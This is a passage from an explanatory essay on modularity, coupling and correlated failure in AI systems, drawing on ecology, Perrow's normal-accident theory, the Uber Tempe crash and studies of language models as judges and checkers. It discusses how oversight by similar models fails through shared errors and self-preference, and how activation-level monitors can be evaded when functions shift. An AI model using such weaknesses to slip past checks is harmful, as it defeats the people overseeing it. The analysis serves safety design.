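Each species has about *SC* partners. Their effects on it are random and partly cancel out, so the combined effect grows only with the square root of their number. The eigenvalues of the interaction matrix, which determine whether disturbances grow or shrink, fill a disc of radius σ√(*SC*). Self-regulation shifts the disc left by *d*, and the system is stable if the whole disc then lies left of zero.

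Let *d* = 1, σ = 0.2 and *C* = 0.1. With 100 species, σ√(*SC*) is 0.2 × √10 ≈ 0.63, so the ecosystem is stable. With 400 species, it is 0.2 × √40 ≈ 1.26, so the ecosystem is unstable. If the 400 species are divided into four isolated groups of 100 and *C* is still 0.1 within each group, the value for each group is 0.63 and all four are stable. But this removes three quarters of the interactions. If each species instead keeps 40 partners, all within its own group, *C* rises to 0.4 within the group and the value is 0.2 × √(100 × 0.4) ≈ 1.26 again. Dividing the species into groups stabilized the ecosystem only when it also reduced the number of links.

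May thought communities would be more stable if their interactions were arranged in blocks, but some later simulations showed the opposite. Grilli and colleagues compared networks with the same number of interactions, either spread evenly or concentrated within two groups. They measured how much self-regulation each network needed to be stable.

If the average interaction is neutral, two groups of equal size need as much self-regulation as an undivided network, as in the example, but groups of unequal size need more. If a quarter of the species are in one group and three quarters in the other, with no links between the groups, species in the larger group have on average 1.2 times as many partners as before. The network then needs about 10% more self-regulation (√1.2 ≈ 1.10).

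Modularity moderately increased stability when interactions were harmful on average and the groups were about the same size. When interactions were beneficial on average, modularity had no effect on stability if the groups were equal in size and reduced it if they were unequal. The benefit practically disappeared in simulations with a more realistic food-web structure, in which larger species eat smaller ones. Grilli and colleagues conclude that no network structure is stabilising in itself, because the effect depends on the strengths of the interactions.

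This matters less for containment than it may seem, because May's condition counts a system as unstable if any part of it is. If one of two isolated groups collapses, the whole system fails the test, even though containment has protected the other group. The springtail experiment measured how far damage spread, which is closer to what an AI designer needs to know. May's condition is more relevant to parts that act on each other in loops, such as AI agents that keep exchanging messages. For such agents, it suggests reducing the number and strength of the links and making each agent better at correcting itself, rather than relying on grouping alone.

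### What trained networks lack

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), brought Kashtan and Alon's work to that field in a 2019 post, *Evolution of Modularity*. He later mentored the AI Safety Camp team, which reviewed the biological theories in 2022. The team wanted to know why evolution produces modular organisms while machine learning often produces tangled networks. If researchers understood the cause, they might train an AI system that keeps its goals in a separate module, where people could change them more easily.

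Ordinary training applies neither of the pressures that Kashtan and Alon or Clune and colleagues studied. It only reduces the loss, usually on a task that stays the same. Many developers add a small penalty for large weights, but the penalty doesn't increase with the distance between units. One reader of the team's review argued that this difference from living systems may explain a lot. Organs may be compact because bodies have to transport food, oxygen and signals, so cells that work together have to be close together. A unit in one layer of an artificial network can connect just as easily to any unit in the next.

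The team replied that locality cannot be the only cause, because networks on computers are sometimes modular too. The team accepted that connection costs play a part but doubted that they explain all biological modularity, since they do not seem to matter much for some kinds of signalling, such as molecular signalling in bacteria.

Developers can add either pressure on purpose. To add a wiring cost, they could give every unit a position and train the network to reduce *L* + λ·Σ|*w*|·*D*², where *L* is now the loss, *w* is the weight of a connection, *D* is its length and λ sets how heavily the wiring term counts. To add modularly varying goals, they could keep changing how the network has to combine the same subtasks.

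Another reader tried varying goals in a small experiment. The reader trained some networks to add two handwritten digits shown side by side, and others to compute *ax* + *by* from the digits *x* and *y*, with *a* and *b* changing every ten passes through the data. The reader replaced one digit and measured how much the activations changed relative to their size. In a fully modular network, many activations would stay the same. The change averaged about 0.68 for plain addition and 0.55 for the varying task, over roughly four runs of each. This suggests a modest effect, but the reader was not satisfied with the measure, and some networks failed to learn the varying task.

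The containment results from ecological experiments are a better guide to accidental faults in AI systems than to deliberate attacks, because a crash in a springtail population involves no adversary looking for a way out of the module. Someone attacking an email assistant will look for whatever the interface lets through.

The biological evidence gives even less reason to think that modularity helps oversight. Evolution kept modules that helped organisms survive, adapt or save on wiring, and no observer had to understand them. Clune and colleagues chose a task that they knew would divide into left and right, and anyone can see that split in drawings of their successful networks. They write that functional modules make evolved networks easier to understand, but a developer who trains a network to handle email has no known division to check against, and the divisions that save the most wiring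 may not match any a person would recognise.

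## Coupling, interaction and shared faults

If a fault travels through a known link, a designer can restrict or monitor that link. The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied a harder case, in which several small failures combine in a way nobody planned for. His *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that some technologies are bound to have such accidents because of how their parts fit together.

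### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow sorted technologies by interactive complexity and by coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another outside the planned sequence of operations, in ways its operators do not expect or cannot see. It is tightly coupled if there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (Perrow's book, quoted in Hidden Cove's *When Accidents Are Normal*). A dam is tightly coupled because a breach floods the valley at once, but it is fairly simple because engineers know what will happen. A university is complex, since its departments affect one another in unexpected ways, but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can wait until next week. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

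Complexity keeps operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling leaves them no time to work it out, so the combination is dangerous. In *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, an essay for The Montreal Review, Perrow describes a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe", but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade.

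In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2008) describes a spacecraft that had orbited Mars for more than nine years. Engineers sent it new software with a coding error that overwrote two memory addresses and stopped the solar panels from turning. The spacecraft then went into a safe mode meant to protect it from such faults, but this happened to leave the radiators, which remove heat, pointing at the sun. The battery overheated and failed, and the engineers could not recover the craft.

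Other researchers studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids, and replied that some organisations run such systems for long periods without a major accident. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists the habits these researchers found. The organisations investigate near misses, look for several explanations of anything odd, keep a few people constantly informed about the whole operation, practise improvising, and let anyone halt work.

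*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an attempt to reconcile the two positions by considering time. An accident can be inevitable in the long run but unlikely during a system's life. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 each year, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 0.4% chance of an accident. The risk rises if staff gradually abandon procedures that seem unnecessary and an emergency then requires close coordination that they no longer practise.

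Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot become highly reliable. That is a demanding standard for consumer products. A household with an email assistant will not hold drills or study near misses, so its safety has to depend mostly on the assistant's design and the company that runs it.

Perrow's claim that nobody could foresee these accidents is weaker. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew of the hazards behind many famous disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but their organisations did not act. Perrow accepted this for some cases and did not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents. But if the theory excludes every foreseeable accident, it becomes hard to test. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues have also objected that Perrow's categories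 are imprecise. Perrow placed industries on the two dimensions by judgement, so two analysts could place the same AI system differently.

The dimensions are more useful as questions about a particular design, namely how long people have to respond and which parts affect each other in ways the plans don't show. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise cautions that applying Perrow's theory to an AI deployment requires describing the relevant interactions.

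### Looser coupling, more interactions

Perrow later recommended modular software in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), in the 2008 draft and in a shorter article with the same title as the draft (Perrow 2011). Integrated software is often cheaper and faster to build, he wrote, but it increases complexity and requires tight coupling. Engineers can test modules alone and then test the interfaces, whereas they can only test an integrated product as a whole. An intruder who takes over one application also has more trouble reaching the kernel in a modular system. Perrow accused Microsoft of integrating Windows tightly to shut out competitors, and warned that power stations and other critical services had come to depend on it.

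Perrow's evidence was thin, and he admitted that he could not prove his charge against Microsoft. He relied heavily on MacCormack's studies of propagation cost, which measure how far design changes spread, not faults or intrusions. Those studies could not include Windows because its code was secret. Perrow also mentioned a 2008 contest in which hackers broke into a Mac in two minutes, while Windows Vista held out for a day and a Linux system survived. He thought Apple's software was more modular than Microsoft's, so the result only partly supports him.

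Under Perrow's theory, dividing a system has mixed effects. Williams and Yampolskiy write that decentralising an organisation reduces coupling but increases complexity, and centralising it does the reverse. The same can happen in software, because an interface can itself fail. RVS's *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a commentary on an aviation accident, counts the interface as a part of the system in its own right. Ten modules form 45 pairs, and each pair that exchanges messages needs an agreed format, agreed timing and a way to handle errors.

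Suppose the developer of the email assistant holds every payment order in a queue for a day so that the householder has time to catch a mistake and cancel the order. The queue loosens the coupling between the planner and the bank, but it also creates a new interaction. If the householder notices that the electricity bill is unpaid and pays it by hand, the payer still sends the queued order the next morning, and the bill is paid twice even though the planner, the queue and the payer have all worked as intended. To prevent this, the developer has to add another link, from the bank statement to the queue, which brings its own errors and delays.

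Collins reports in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* that Perrow expected little from fixes that add complexity and preferred to reduce the harm a failure can do. The €500 limit on the payer reduces that harm with one simple rule, which works however the modules interact.

### Inside one network

Coupling inside a neural network is about as tight as it can be. Each layer works on the numbers the previous layer has just produced, so there is no pause in which a person could step in. A language model has slightly more slack between steps, because it writes one word or part of a word at a time and a monitor can stop it partway through. Redundancy provides another kind of slack, because if several units carry overlapping information, losing one may change little.

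The buffers are mostly at the output. A developer can hold back an answer when the network's confidence is low, or put a delay between the answer and any action. The hidden interactions are in the weights, where one change may affect several abilities, and in the input, where details that seem irrelevant may affect the answer. Williams and Yampolskiy cite image classifiers that fail when someone alters a single pixel. One explanation is that these networks use real patterns in the images that people cannot see. A network that reads scanned bills could also depend on such patterns, in which case a new scanner might change how the network reads the amounts.

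Perrow's theory therefore applies to monolithic models too. Kroll and colleagues note that a large model combines a vast array of components, inputs and human choices, even though treating it as a single component may seem to reduce interactions. A modular design moves some of these interactions to places where people can record them.

### Between the components of one product

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced what each part of the software had done.

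The software was modular. One part combined data from radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Another part predicted each object's path from its label and earlier positions. A third planned how to steer and brake.

Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. It also treated any object labelled "other" as stationary. The designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian.

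| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
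| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Wait ends; alarm sounds and car plans to slow gradually |

A wrong label need not have been fatal, because Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane the whole time and her successive positions would have shown this. But each time the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions.

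The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how this affected the car's ability to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and travelling at 44.6 mph. Within those limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop in time.

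The software then waited one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. During the wait, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the wait, it was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

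These design choices made one another worse. Unstable labels probably made false alarms more likely, which gave Uber a reason to delay braking. But the delay used up time in the cases where unstable labels had already made the software slow to recognise a hazard.

In Perrow's terms, the slack was the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact, and the hidden interaction was the effect of labelling on memory. The main buffer was the operator, who was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

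The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority if both sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Each module could brake the car, but neither could act as a backup for the other because nobody had designed an interface between them.

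The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. The accident fits Perrow's mechanism better than his claim about foresight, because anyone could have predicted that people would cross a road away from a crosswalk.

The Tempe crash also supports Leveson's view, which Kroll and colleagues share, that safety belongs to the whole system, including its managers and operators. The wrong labels were errors, but the system was designed to drop old positions, wait a second and not brake hard. The braking module would have passed a separate test because it waited as specified. Using Leveson's approach, an analyst would instead start with the unacceptable outcome, hitting a pedestrian, and work out which combinations of software,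 staffing and management could lead to it.

The modular design did help investigators, who could read the label, predicted path and plan at each moment and find the interaction that caused the trouble. A single network that turned images directly into steering commands might have left no such record. Uber could also correct specific faults, and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. Fortune reports Uber's estimate that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. But the readable messages did not help anyone oversee the car during the drive, because nobody was reading them and the software did not warn the operator that its labels kept changing.

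### Between copies of one model

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they may fail in the same way even if they exchange no messages and therefore seem loosely coupled. If a million households use the same email assistant, a mistake by one household's copy does not directly affect the others, but an email that fools one copy may fool them all.

Suppose the assistant misreads 1% of bills, and a power company sends a bill to 100,000 of the households. If the errors are independent, about 1,000 households will pay the wrong amount, give or take a few dozen, and the bank can correct them over the next few days. If the errors instead depend entirely on the bill's layout, 99 layouts out of 100 will cause no errors, and all 100,000 assistants will misread the other one on the same morning. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but 100,000 errors at once could overwhelm the bank's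 staff.

The slack here is the time between the first failure and the rest. A developer can lengthen it by releasing an update to 1% of households a week before the others. The buffers are the differences between households, such as their payment limits and approved payees. When Perrow asked why the dominance of Windows had not caused a catastrophe, he credited differences of this kind, since billions of users had millions of different combinations of antivirus software, firewalls and networks.

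Shared services and schedules can create hidden interactions. In August 2007, so many customers of Skype, an internet phone service, downloaded a routine Windows update at once that they overloaded Skype's system. Skype had software to recover from overloads, but a previously unknown bug stopped it from working, and the service failed for two days. Perrow notes that the bug had been dormant for four years. Microsoft had not considered how its update schedule might affect another company's network.

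AI agents can also affect each other through shared files and databases. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes labelling each entry with its source, limiting who may write, and dividing agents into isolated cells so that a cascade cannot spread beyond one cell. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that bad behaviour may spread faster among agents that are too similar. A new model version can change how a whole group of agents behaves, so *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls for retesting every updated agent. These papers offer proposals and warnings but no measured reductions in accidents.

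In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring by firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same ranking, the figure would be 75%. Some agreement is desirable because some applicants are unsuitable, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has fewer chances of a fair assessment elsewhere.

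### Checkers that miss the same faults

Designers often add checkers to catch a module's mistakes. Suppose three checkers each miss 5% of faulty payment orders. If their misses are independent, 0.05³ = 0.0125% of the faulty orders, or one in 8,000, get past all three.

A common-mode failure is the failure of several parts at once from a cause they share. Suppose a tenth of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a scan too blurred for any of them to read. All three then miss the same 0.5% of faulty orders. Each checker misses another 4.5% independently, so all three miss a further 0.045³ ≈ 0.009% by coincidence. In total, all three miss about 0.51% of faulty orders, or one in 196, about 40 times the rate if all their misses were independent.

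More generally, if *n* checkers each miss a share *q* of the faults, and a fraction β of those misses have a shared cause, the share of faults that all of them miss is approximately

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

Adding checkers shrinks only the second term. A fourth checker would lower the total from 0.509% to 0.500%, whereas halving β would lower it to 0.26%. Three checkers are still ten times better than one, but a developer who assumes they fail independently will expect far more safety than they provide.

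Software engineers once hoped to make software failures independent by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. The classic test of this idea is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

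Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults the researchers found affected more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong with rounded numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so they did not come from one teacher or classroom. Some parts of the problem were hard, and programmers got them wrong in the same way.

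Knight and Leveson stress that they tested one small problem, mostly with inexperienced programmers, and do not conclude that voting never works. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work that found useful gains in reliability even when versions did not fail independently. However, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggests that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent shared faults.

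Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train many of them on similar text with similar methods. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, but accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

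Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for chance. Its simplest version is

*k* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ)/(1 − *c*ₑ)

where *c*ₒ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected if they were independent. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so *c*ₑ is 82%. If *c*ₒ is 91%, *k* is 0.5. The researchers' full measure also considers which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

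Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models were more similar to each other. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. A model overseeing a similar one may therefore share its errors and mark them as correct.

Part of the pattern may come from the tests. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and if an answer key contains mistakes, two accurate models will both be marked wrong for the same correct answers. Goel and colleagues add that their findings are correlational and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. Still, studies of newer models and other tasks provide similar evidence.

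Several of these studies convert correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.44 among six leading models that judged pairs of answers. Those six are equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9 independent judges, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.44 ≈ 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) got a similar result with nine judges from seven model families. Together, the nine did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge.

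Asking one model repeatedly helps even less than asking different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate unfamiliar quantities. Thirty answers from one model were typically worth about 1.1 independent estimates. If their errors were only as correlated as those of different models, thirty answers would be worth about 1.65.

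Voting can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

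Choosing checkers from different companies does not ensure that they have different weaknesses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) likewise found that a shared training lineage did not predict shared errors. Mixing strong and weak models worked better. On one test, six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Adding five models with freely available weights raised that to 3.8, because the two groups' errors were almost unrelated. The added models were less accurate on that test, so a developer has to weigh diversity against accuracy.

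A checker that works by a different method may be more useful than another model. The payer's list of approved payees doesn't depend on emails, so neither a blurred scan nor a persuasive message can change who is on it. The list has its own weaknesses, such as outdated entries, but they have little in common with a language model's.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

Extra safeguards also add parts that can interact. Perrow writes that safety devices cause many accidents, and cites Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied near misses with nuclear weapons.

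One of Perrow's examples began during a heat wave in September 1991. AT&T, a telephone company, switched a New York station from the public grid to its own generators, a routine way to relieve the grid. An incorrectly set protective relay caused the equipment that converted the current to fail. Backup batteries took over but lasted only six hours. Some alarms were broken, and according to the workers' union, managers had ordered others disabled. The three employees who monitored the power were away all day at a class about a new alarm system. When the batteries ran out, the region's air traffic controllers lost contact with pilots, and airlines cancelled more than 400 flights.

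In a 2004 article about guarding nuclear sites, Sagan described three ways redundancy can backfire. Extra parts can add common-mode failures, people may neglect a duty because they assume someone else is doing it, and organisations may take greater risks because they feel protected. The same could happen with the email assistant. A householder who knows that three models have approved a payment has less reason to read it, and a developer who trusts the checkers might raise the €500 limit.

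False alarms make this worse. If three checkers must all approve a payment, and each independently blocks 2% of good payments by mistake, the assistant will block about 5.9% of good payments. The household may then start to override every warning without reading it. Shared errors would reduce false alarms but also let more bad payments through. Uber faced a similar conflict between needless and late braking, and dealt with it by adding the one-second wait.

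## Whether the parts of a trained network do separate jobs

A payment limit or an extra checker acts on what a neural network does, so developers can use either one without looking inside the network. But they can inspect the part of a network that schedules payments, or remove the part that could write a fake invoice, only if that part exists.

### Why switching parts off is the stronger test

The easiest way to look for specialised parts is to record a network's activations during two tasks and pick out the units that respond mostly to one of them. This selectivity is weak evidence of what a unit does, because a unit can carry information that the rest of the network never uses. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* uses a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, in which a picture of a car's speedometer shows the car's speed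 but not what makes it move.

Saha and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks on a stream of noisy motion and colour signals, with a cue indicating which of the two to report. Using a standard statistical method, they found one direction in the activations that accounted for 77% of the variation in the motion signal and another that accounted for 76% of the variation in colour, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

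Ablation tests what a network depends on by switching parts of it off, but a single ablation cannot show that a part does a separate job. If switching off a group of units lowers the email assistant's accuracy by 30 points at reading bills and 2 points at scheduling them, the units may be specialised for reading, or reading may be the harder task and get worse with damage anywhere. A double dissociation rules out the second explanation, because it also requires an ablation that impairs scheduling but not reading. It can still miss a part that has a backup. If two groups of units can each read bills, switching off either one alone does no harm, so neither seems to be involved.

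### Clusters in the weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues looked for modules using only the connection weights. They divided each network into 12 clusters of units and measured the share of each cluster's total connection weight that ran to other clusters. Each of six large image classifiers was more clustered than 99 out of 100 copies of itself with shuffled weights. The clustering seems to come from learning. In a precursor to this paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), networks that were trained on random images but could not learn them ended up no more clustered than random networks with the same mix of weights.

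Developers can also train networks to form clusters. Filan and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that made small networks more clustered with little drop in accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a penalty of this kind on image classifiers so that people could study each cluster independently. In the paper's first version, they reported that the clusters learned different and smaller circuits (the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks). In the abstract of a later version, they report that the circuits were smaller but that the clustered networks showed no more specialisation by task. An analyst tracing how such a network recognises a 7 has fewer connections to follow, but no more reason to expect one cluster to handle sevens.

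*Are Neural Nets Modular?* started from function instead. The researchers froze a trained network and searched for a small set of weights that could still do one part of its job. Networks that had learned to add and multiply used partly separate weights for the two operations. But networks that had to add two separate pairs of numbers learned addition twice, once for each pair. When the researchers removed the weights that one recurrent network needed for the first sum, its accuracy fell to 2% on that sum and stayed at 100% on the second. Removing the weights for the second sum had the opposite effect.

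This is a nearly perfect double dissociation between two parts that do the same job. It makes containment harder, because someone who finds and deletes the weights for a dangerous ability may leave a second copy that other inputs can trigger.

### Two modules that needed to share one bit

For *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman built networks with two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The task could be solved modularly, with each module classifying its own digit and sending the other module only one bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

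Every neuron was connected to all the others in its module. The researchers varied *p*, the share of the possible connections between the two modules that existed. In this design, the modularity score *Q* is

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

which runs from 0 when all the connections exist to 0.5 when none do. The researchers measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a second network to identify the digits from one module's activations, to see whether the module held information about its own digit only. They silenced a module to see which digit became harder to identify. And they changed one digit at a time to see how much each module's activations changed.

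By all three measures, specialisation rose sharply only when the modules were almost disconnected. It was still weak when *Q* was above 0.4. A *Q* of 0.4 corresponds to a *p* of 1/9, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. Even 69 connections can carry far more than the one bit the task required. Accuracy also rose as the researchers added connections, so training would favour using them.

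An earlier version, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), gives thresholds for specialisation in modules of 100 neurons. On two of its three measures, specialisation began to rise only when *Q* passed 0.49, meaning fewer than 1% of the possible connections between modules existed. The third measure rose gradually from the start, but only slightly until *Q* reached about 0.4. A network with a *Q* of 0.35 could therefore have little or no specialisation.

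The modules also specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because each digit then carried information about the other. When both modules received both images, specialisation depended mainly on their size, and they specialised once each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. Large language models usually have spare capacity, so if a developer built the email assistant's reader and planner from such models and trained them together, a lack of capacity would probably not force them to divide the work.

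Specialisation also changed while a network was running, dropping as soon as the modules exchanged signals over many connections. If one digit appeared before the other, the module that had not yet received its own digit began to process its neighbour's. A test at a single moment could therefore find a division of labour that disappears a few steps later.

These were tiny networks with a simple task, and larger ones may behave differently. But the task was unusually easy to divide, so it probably doesn't explain the failure to specialise. Penalising overlap in function may work better than reducing the number of connections. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* trained recurrent networks to reduce the information shared by two groups of units. On a memory task with two independent channels, networks without this penalty mixed the channels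 across their units. Networks with the penalty developed separate functions before they developed separate wiring.

### Modules that cut across neurons

Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their networks may have contained specialised groups that did not match the two modules they built. Saha and colleagues looked for such groups in subspaces. A subspace is a set of directions within the space of possible activations, just as the directions along a floor are some of the directions in a room.

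Suppose a network has two units with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, and it uses their sum to read bills and their difference to schedule. Silencing either unit damages both tasks. But an experimenter could replace *h*₁ with (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/2 and *h*₂ with (*h*₂ − *h*₁)/2. The sum is then always zero and the difference is unchanged, so the network can no longer read bills but can still schedule. The two tasks therefore have separate subspaces, even though each uses both units.

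To find such directions in real networks, Saha and colleagues trained a matrix *M* that converts the activations *h* into new coordinates, *z* = *Mh*. One block of coordinates is for the first task, one is for the second, and the remainder holds everything else. They set a block to zero, converted the result back with *M*⁻¹ and let the network continue, and they repeated this at every time step. Their double-dissociation score is

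min(Δ₁, Δ₂) − max(δ₁, δ₂)

or zero if this is negative. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the losses of accuracy on the tasks that the two ablations target, while δ₁ and δ₂ are the losses on the tasks they should spare. The networks trained on motion and colour gave these average results:

| Directions removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
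| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so removing the motion subspace destroyed nearly all the ability to judge motion. The smaller targeted loss is 31.4 points and the larger side effect is 3.6, which gives a score of about 0.28. The last row shows that both tasks also relied on directions outside the two subspaces, so the division is incomplete.

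In the tanh networks trained on 11 tasks, this score was 0.00 for single neurons, 0.37 for rotated subspaces and 0.47 for general linear subspaces, for which *M* may also stretch and slant the axes. Single neurons scored zero even though 30% of them varied mainly with one of the two tasks compared. A more careful search for the best groups of neurons gave a score of only 0.08.

A more flexible search might create a separation that the network does not have. To check this, Saha and colleagues tested random matrices on the motion and colour networks, stretching the space as much as the trained matrices did. The random matrices scored 0.0009 on average, compared with 0.26 for the trained ones. Matrices trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The separation therefore seems to be a real property of the networks.

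The method did not separate tasks that share a computation. In one pair, the first task was to compare two stimuli, and the second was to make the same comparison with a delay between the stimuli. The best score for this pair was 0.05 with softplus units and zero with tanh units. A developer who wants to remove a model's ability to write fake invoices but keep its ability to write real ones is probably also dealing with tasks that share a computation.

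Evidence from language models is less direct. In models with up to 1.5 billion weights, Saha and colleagues found one subspace in which sentences with the same grammar lay close together and another in which paraphrases did. They tested these subspaces by using them to look up similar sentences. They did not check whether removing the first would damage the model's grammar but spare its handling of meaning, so their result is closer to selectivity than to a double dissociation.

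Modules of this kind are useful for analysis, because someone who knows the right directions can monitor one function or suppress it while the network runs. But nothing in the network enforces the separation. Every unit still sends its output to the next layer, so signals for one task can affect the other. Further training can also move a function to new directions without any visible change in the wiring, and a monitor on the old directions would then miss it. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can leave out the step that suppresses the function.

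### Experts grouped by subject

In an ordinary mixture of experts, the router chooses experts separately for each token (a word or part of a word), and the experts tend to specialise in features such as prepositions and punctuation. Almost any text therefore uses most of the experts.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) changed the training so that all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts. Most documents keep to one subject, so experts that are often in the same pool come to specialise in related subjects, without anyone labelling the training text.

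For each token *t*, the router gives every expert *i* a probability *p*ₜ(*i*). EMO averages these probabilities over the whole document and puts the *d* experts with the highest averages in the pool *D*. It then rules out all other experts and rescales the probabilities of those that remain:

*p̂*ₜ(*i*) = *p*ₜ(*i*) / Σⱼ *p*ₜ(*j*) if *i* is in *D*, and 0 otherwise

where the sum covers the experts *j* in the pool. Each token uses the *k* experts with the highest rescaled probabilities.

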